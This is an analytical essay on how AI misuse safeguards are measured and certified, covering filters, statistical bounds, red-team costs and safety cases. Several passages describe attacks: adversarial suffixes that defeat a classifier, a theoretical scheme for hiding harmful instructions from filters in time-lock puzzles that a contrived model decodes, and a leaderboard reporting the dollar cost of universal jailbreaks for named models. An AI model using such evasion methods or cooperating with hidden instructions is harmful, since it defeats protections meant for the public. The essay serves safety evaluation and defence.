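In November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because they "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development.

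The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which some coverage conflated with the release pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) makes clear that the six weeks apply to training and that no particular incident prompted that delay. The release pause depends on the classifiers rather than a date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause's general purpose is to keep safety and security measures in step with development. Separately, Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

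A filter that works as well as before can become inadequate when a new model makes misuse more harmful. If each successful misuse does twice as much harm, the safeguards have to let through half as many cases to keep the total harm the same. The skills that make a model more useful to attackers may also help them disguise their requests better.

By the time of the decision, Anthropic had several kinds of classifier, self-assessment, account monitoring, a bounty programme and a procedure for rapid repairs. It still judged that weak misuse classifiers were reason enough to hold back a release, so it evidently didn't think the other layers made up for them. This supports the argument for improving the main detector first. The decision is also more persuasive than most company statements about safety because it was expensive, and Amodei wrote that it had delayed some launches. But the quoted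 explanation doesn't give the standard in figures or show how far short the classifiers fell, so outsiders can't check whether the next release meets it.

### Misuse that nobody counts

In September 2026, after Anthropic released a report on malicious uses of Claude, AP (2026) relayed the company's statement that it had blocked every malicious activity it identified. A company could truthfully say this even if it found only a tenth of the misuse on its service. A rise in reported cases is also hard to interpret, since it could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic's earlier counts did not include the cases it later found through self-assessment.

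The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it publishes more than most, so its prominence doesn't show that its safeguards are better or worse than its competitors'. Even its 2025 safeguards report is redacted and omits the detailed threat models and the evidence about services that partner companies run.

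The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers the controls that leading developers use or study, along with their known limitations. It leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, although the contractor chats went unfiltered because of an organisational failure.

Providers could estimate some of the uncounted misuse from figures they already have. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Two detection methods can serve as the two catches. Suppose self-assessment finds 80 harmful operations, older methods find 60, and 40 are on both lists. Self-assessment has then found two thirds of the operations that the older methods found. If it also finds two thirds of all harmful operations, there are 80 ÷ ⅔ = 120 in total. The two lists contain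 100 different operations, so about 20 are on neither list.

This calculation assumes that the two methods miss operations independently. If both tend to miss the same well-hidden ones, as the evidence on correlated failure suggests, the true number is higher than 20. The estimate would still be more informative than a list of the cases a company caught. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could make such an estimate without publishing anyone's conversations, if their access includes the records of detected misuse.

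## What could be guaranteed about the whole system

Even a good estimate of the misuse that a company has missed describes the past. Customers and regulators also want to know how the complete stack will perform against people who haven't attacked it yet. Companies and researchers make four kinds of claim about this, listed here from the strongest in logical form to the weakest:

| Kind of claim | Example | Main assumptions |
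|---|---|---|
| Proof for every input in a defined class | No added text of up to 20 tokens can hide a request that the filter recognises | The attacks that matter belong to the class |
| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, at most 1% of requests from this source get through | Future requests come from the same source, and the system doesn't change |
| Failed effort | Ten skilled attackers failed in 1,000 hours | Real attackers have no more skill, time or luck |
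| Estimated harm | The service adds at most one successful attack in 500 years | The testers resemble real attackers, and experts know roughly how many attackers there are and how long they persist |

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a harm estimate, even though the estimate can go wrong at every step. A proof covering 20 tokens of added text contributes little to that estimate, although it allows no exceptions within its class.

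### Filters that come with a proof

In 2023, attack programs could defeat a model's safety training by adding strings of odd-looking text to a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, responded with a procedure called erase-and-check:

1. An ordinary filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The procedure deletes the last token and checks again, then deletes the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit.
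3. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the limit is 20 tokens and an attacker adds 15 to a harmful request that the filter recognises. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags it. This works for any 15 tokens, including combinations that nobody has tried. Therefore, whatever text an attacker adds within the limit, erase-and-check blocks at least the share of harmful requests that the filter flags without an attack.

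Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, flagged all 120 in its test. Those figures are also the certified detection rates for erase-and-check. Without erase-and-check, an attack program reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding twelve tokens.

The guarantee covers only added text. It does not cover attackers who reword a request, translate it or spread it over several messages. It also does not cover the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed in plain form. The 92% detection rate was measured on one collection of requests, so applying the proof to a real service still depends on a statistical claim.

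The number of checks grows quickly for wider classes. For a prompt of 100 tokens, covering up to 20 tokens at the end takes 21 checks, covering a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere takes about 1,800, and covering any six scattered tokens takes about 1.3 billion. Even on the short prompts in the study, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. As under any veto rule, each check also adds another chance of a false alarm, though both filters still passed at least 97% of harmless prompts when the additions came at the end.

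Proofs are more useful for rules that software can check exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they happen. A gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, because the record of past payments shows whether the next one would break the rule. It can't enforce a ban on emailing personal information with the same certainty, because identifying personal information requires a fallible classifier. Most of the harms that detectors look for can't be checked exactly either. A stack can therefore have proven limits on spending, access or the number of requests, but its detectors remain unproven.

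### A proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, filters outside the model cannot provide such guarantees for every harmful request and every model.

Their main result concerns an input filter that runs much faster than the model it protects and has to let most harmless prompts through. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computation. The classic puzzle asks for

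r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver has to square r and its successors t times, one after another, and extra processors don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut, so puzzles are quick to make and slow to solve.

In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the filter can run. The locked instruction looks like random digits. Language models use random digits to choose between possible next words, so the attacker can use the locked instruction in their place to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model being attacked recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. The filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

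Ball and colleagues prove related results for other filters:

| Filter | Limit on its computing power | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Input filter, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | Any practical amount | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Input filter, when the model has a public key | Any practical amount | Public-key encryption exists |
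| Output filter | Any practical amount, even more than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Input filter that rewrites prompts | Limited, and only certain edits | A watermark can survive those edits |

The output result also depends on how the proof defines harm. A "harmfulness oracle" decides which answers are harmful, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also emphasises this separation. The assumption is reasonable for a business plan whose harmful effects appear only once someone carries it out, but it fits less well when an expert can recognise dangerous instructions by reading them.

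These theorems show only that some model exists for which filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived. Nobody has shown that a commercial model unlocks hidden instructions in this way. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as when attackers used a supposedly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million in 2016. The theorems are a good reason to distrust a filter around a model from an untrusted source, because that model could have been built to cooperate with attackers, but they are weaker evidence about a company's filter around its own model.

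The theorems also cover only filters that can't examine the model's internals. They don't cover probes, which can, although nobody has proved that a probe would succeed where the filters fail. They also don't cover account limits, identity checks or later investigation. A filter could still stop 99% of the attacks people actually send without contradicting the theorems. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), has a more restrained title that suits the results better.

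### What a clean test run can show

Statistical claims give up certainty about every input in return for a bound on how often the system fails. Suppose a stack lets through a share p of harmful requests. The chance that it blocks n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

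If a stack blocks all 300 requests in a test, the statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. To show directly that the stack fails at most once in a million requests, a team would need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one request gets through. This arithmetic explains Kaur's finding that current test suites are much too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

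The choice of formula can change the bound a lot. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, which is more general. For 300 clean trials, it gives a bound of 7% instead of 1%, and reaching a bound of one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion trials. The paper acknowledges that such a cautious bound could make developers abandon models that are safe enough.

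Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader misses a quarter of successful attacks, 300 apparently clean trials support a bound no tighter than about 1.3%.

Operators can also use statistics to choose a detector's threshold. Ray applies a method called conformal calibration to agents, in which the operator collects examples of harmful actions and scores them. Suppose there are 999 examples, and the operator sets the threshold at the lowest score. A new harmful action from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most one in 1,000. With only 99 examples, the limit is one in 100, and an operator who insists on one in 1,000 would have to block everything. Ray notes that a certificate can be valid but useless in this way.

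Attackers break the assumption that new actions come from the same source as the examples. Ray shows that the guarantee doesn't hold when someone alters what the detector reads, unless the operator adds a safety margin for the largest alteration they expect. Even without an attacker, blocking one action may lead an agent to try another, and scores from agents that were never blocked don't show how often this happens. Risk also adds up over long tasks. If each of 50 steps has a 0.1% chance of an undetected violation, the chance for the whole task can be as high as 5%.

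### Why two bounds can't simply be multiplied

Suppose an input filter and an output filter each stop all 300 cases in their own tests, which gives each an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. Without evidence on how often both miss the same case, the lowest upper bound the company can claim for the pair is also 1%. Multiplying the two bounds to get 0.01% would assume that the filters' misses are independent.

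The company can multiply the two filters' miss rates if it measures the output filter's rate on requests that the input filter has missed. If the output filter stops all 300 of 300 such requests, its miss rate on them is at most 1%. But collecting 300 misses from an input filter that misses 1% takes about 30,000 harmful requests. If the company tested both filters together on 30,000 requests and none got through, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.01% directly. Testing the layers separately therefore takes just as many requests, and the measured gap between predicted and actual stack performance is another reason to test the whole stack.

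Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before AI filters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that if an observer has no other information, and a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

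t₀/(t₀ + t).

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To have the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours, someone would have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Other evidence helps only modestly. If a company's last ten products all met their reliability targets, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record, careful design and long testing can together support somewhat higher reliability claims, but not claims several orders of magnitude higher.

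Repairs also make guarantees harder because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini therefore argue that confidence in the repaired program has to come from another long period without failures. An AI company that retrains its filter every day never gets such a period. If it ran 10,000 fresh attacks against each day's version and none succeeded, it could claim only that the version's failure rate was at most 0.03%. Rapid repair probably makes users safer, but it limits what the company can show statistically.

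Littlewood and Strigini also suggest assigning a probability to each assumption. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of requests, and an engineer is 90% sure that their misses are independent. The pair misses 0.01% of requests if the engineer is right, and may miss up to 1% if not. The cautious estimate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%, about eleven times the figure for independent misses. Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the assumption is wrong, so measuring how often both filters miss the same request would be more useful than improving either filter.

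A minimum probability that the whole system is safe can be calculated without assuming that its layers fail independently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the example of a care robot with three layers that meet their own requirements with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. If the robot is safe whenever all three layers meet their requirements, it is safe with a probability of at least 77%, because the chance that at least one layer fails is at most 5% + 10% + 8% = 23%. The paper presents these figures as an illustration and states that they are not a certification.

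### What failed attacks can show

Human and automated attackers don't sample requests at random, so their failures support a different kind of claim, namely that attackers with certain skills and resources tried for a certain time and didn't succeed.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, express such a claim in dollars. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an expert against four leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in one of five domains. On average, the random attacks produced one universal jailbreak for every $58 spent attacking Grok 4.5 and every $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack of either kind was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

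For those two models, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, at most about 0.3% of such attacks do, so an attacker who draws from the same pool would need at least 333 tries on average. After adding the cost of testing each attack, they report with 95% confidence that the total would exceed $14,200.

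This figure is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which no universal jailbreak turned up, including Grok and biology, so it mostly reflects the size of the test. A model a thousand times harder to break would have received the same figure. It also applies only to attackers who use this toolkit, which doesn't include attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The automated grader missed 24% of the answers that people judged to be successful attacks, and a third of those in biology. Timm and colleagues say that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee security, although failing it shows that a model lacks defences already in use elsewhere.

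A safety claim based on failed attempts to break a system can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new attack method. Anthropic's two-stage cascade had a good record in the bounty programme until outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case connects such evidence to a decision through a written, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous skills from cases that rely on safeguards around a capable model.

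Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case for a capable model. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. The method has five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask.
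2. Paid attackers try to get answers from the protected assistant. For each attacker, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time whenever an attacker in the main test would have been banned.
4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to the number of answers that a complete attempt would need.
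5. A risk model converts the extra time into expected harm.

The risk model multiplies the number of attempts a year, a, by the damage from a success, D, and by the average chance of success:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) is their chance of success after working for time t. Safeguards delay that success. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the evasion time from the red-team test.

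Suppose, with invented figures, that ten novices a year make an attempt. Each needs 120 answers, at two a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Getting past the safeguards takes an extra half day per answer:

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 240 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 20% | 0.20 |
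| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 5% | 0.05 |

If a success causes $1 billion of damage, the protected assistant adds (0.05 − 0.01) × $1 billion, or $40 million, of harm a year. Without safeguards, it would add $190 million. The weak point of this estimate is the column on persistence. No red-team test can determine whether 5% or 10% of novices would work for 120 days, and at 10% the added harm rises from $40 million to $90 million.

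Clymer and colleagues pay close attention to the attackers' incentives. The developer they describe pays contractors a bonus for successful attacks, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and gives none of them shares in the company. The attackers can also choose the easiest requests first, which a real novice couldn't do. This makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which in a safety case is better than making them look stronger.

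The developer keeps testing after release. Once the model forecasts that risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. With their example figures, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts.

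The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline begins when the developer recognises the danger. Detection can therefore take up to two months in this example, and a developer who finds out later than that will miss the three-month limit if the repair takes the full month. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely publicised.

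The example follows a procedure from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer should first state what the safeguards have to prevent, against whom and under which assumptions. It should then list the safeguards, including those that limit what the system does, limit who can use it, or keep these limits effective over time. Next, it should gather evidence, preferably with help from outsiders, and set a schedule for retesting. Finally, it should decide whether the evidence and the schedule are sufficient. The principles don't set a pass mark, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

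### A safety case for a small service

A hypothetical company runs a text-only chemistry tutor whose model could help a novice make one particular toxic chemical. Its safety system has four layers: the model's own refusals, a classifier that reads each question and answer together, a nightly review of each account, and an identity check for new customers. The figures in this outline are invented.

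| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Threat | A novice with less than $30,000 who needs about 60 detailed answers over at least six weeks. Experts, insiders and theft of the model need separate cases. |
| Claim | The service adds at most 0.002 expected successful attacks a year. |
| Evidence for each layer | The classifier misses 2% of 3,000 new harmful exchanges. The nightly review misses 10% of 300 simulated harmful accounts. A banned user needs five hours to pass the identity check again. |
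| End-to-end test | Ten paid attackers spend 100 hours each on the complete stack, with the thresholds that real customers face. The fastest needs three hours per answer. |
| Shared failure causes | The classifier and the nightly review use the same base model and the same written definition of harm. |
| Monitoring | A bounty programme, a weekly search of public forums, an alarm if any layer stops running, and human review of 300 random conversations a week. |
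| Response time | Two weeks to notice a serious jailbreak and one week to repair it or switch off chemistry answers. |
| Conditions that void the case | A new model, image or file uploads, a layer that is off for more than a day, a jailbreak that pushes the estimate above the limit, or evidence that fewer answers are enough. |

The claim comes from the end-to-end test. At three hours each, 60 answers take 180 hours. The review closes an account after about ten answers, so six bans bring the total to 210 hours. Experts estimate that there would be one attempt through the service every two years, and that 20% of novices would persist without safeguards but only 2% would put in 210 extra hours. If those who persist have a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, half the limit. Without safeguards it would be 0.01. The company cautiously subtracts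 nothing for attacks that would succeed without its service.

The miss rates for the separate layers don't enter this calculation. The company couldn't multiply 2% by 10% even if the misses were independent, because one is a percentage of exchanges and the other is a percentage of accounts. The layer tests help engineers find which part has failed when the end-to-end result gets worse.

A reviewer should question the 180-hour estimate first. The fastest attacker got 33 answers in 100 hours, and the company assumed that the remaining 27 would come at the same speed. But that attacker may have learned a method that makes the rest much quicker to get. The company could measure the actual time by extending the test for that one attacker, which would take few resources.

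The shared definition of harm needs its own test. The company could ask outside chemists to label 500 exchanges without reading its policy, then look for exchanges they labeled dangerous that neither detector flagged. Moving the nightly review to a different base model would remove the other shared cause, if the replacement performs as well.

The weekly sample of 300 conversations can reveal a filter that has stopped working, but it can't find rare misuse. If the service handles a million conversations a week and the sample is clean, as many as 10,000 of them could still be harmful, by the rule of three. The bounty programme and the forum searches are more likely to find a new jailbreak.

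Suppose a bounty participant spends 40 hours developing a method that then produces each answer in minutes. If experts think 10% of novices would persist for 40 hours, the estimate rises to 0.005 a year, above the limit, and the company begins its response. An attempt takes at least six weeks, and the company has allowed three for noticing and responding. That leaves three weeks to spare, but only if someone on duty has the authority to switch off chemistry answers. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release.

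The case covers only this service. If the company also sold the tutor through a partner that didn't review accounts, the 30 hours for bans would disappear and the nightly review would catch nothing. For this reason, GovAI recommends reporting on each major way of offering a model. It also points out that current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and leave out much of the rest of the stack.

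### Objections to safety cases

Critics can fairly say that the final number is largely guesswork, because nobody has observed enough attempts to know how many novices would persist for 210 hours. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally more useful than no model. This is persuasive if the company publishes a range and shows which guesses matter most. A single figure such as 0.001 would seem more precise than it is. Cautious guesses at every step don't solve the problem either, because they can together produce a false alarm that restricts a useful product.

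The company also writes the case for a product it wants to release. Outside reviewers can help if they can run their own attacks and challenge the assumptions, which is why the AI Security Institute recommends involving third parties. Feakins wants frontier AI developers to learn more from established safety engineering methods. Those methods can expose a missing step in an argument, but they can't supply data that nobody has.

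Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway means that one company's carelessness can make every company's safety case easier to make. If a competitor's model is easy to jailbreak, novices already have a capable assistant, so releasing another adds little harm. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker stopped by one model can look for another, and their costs of $58 and $278 suggest that this wouldn't be difficult. A regulator could require each company to calculate the added harm as if no other unprotected model were available.

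If one answer or one afternoon is enough to cause serious harm, the company has no time to notice a jailbreak and respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. A safety case covering them would have to show that almost no attempt succeeds, and the rule of three makes that very hard to demonstrate.

Safety engineers in other industries have dealt with this limit in two ways. According to Littlewood and Strigini, civil aircraft guidelines in the early 1990s called for good software development practice instead of a measured failure rate, because no method could confirm that software met the required rate. British nuclear guidelines did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

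The British approach would suit AI services better. A company could decide in advance the lowest failure rate it will ever claim for its filters, then ask whether the product would be acceptable at that rate. If not, it could remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or offer the capability only to customers it has checked.
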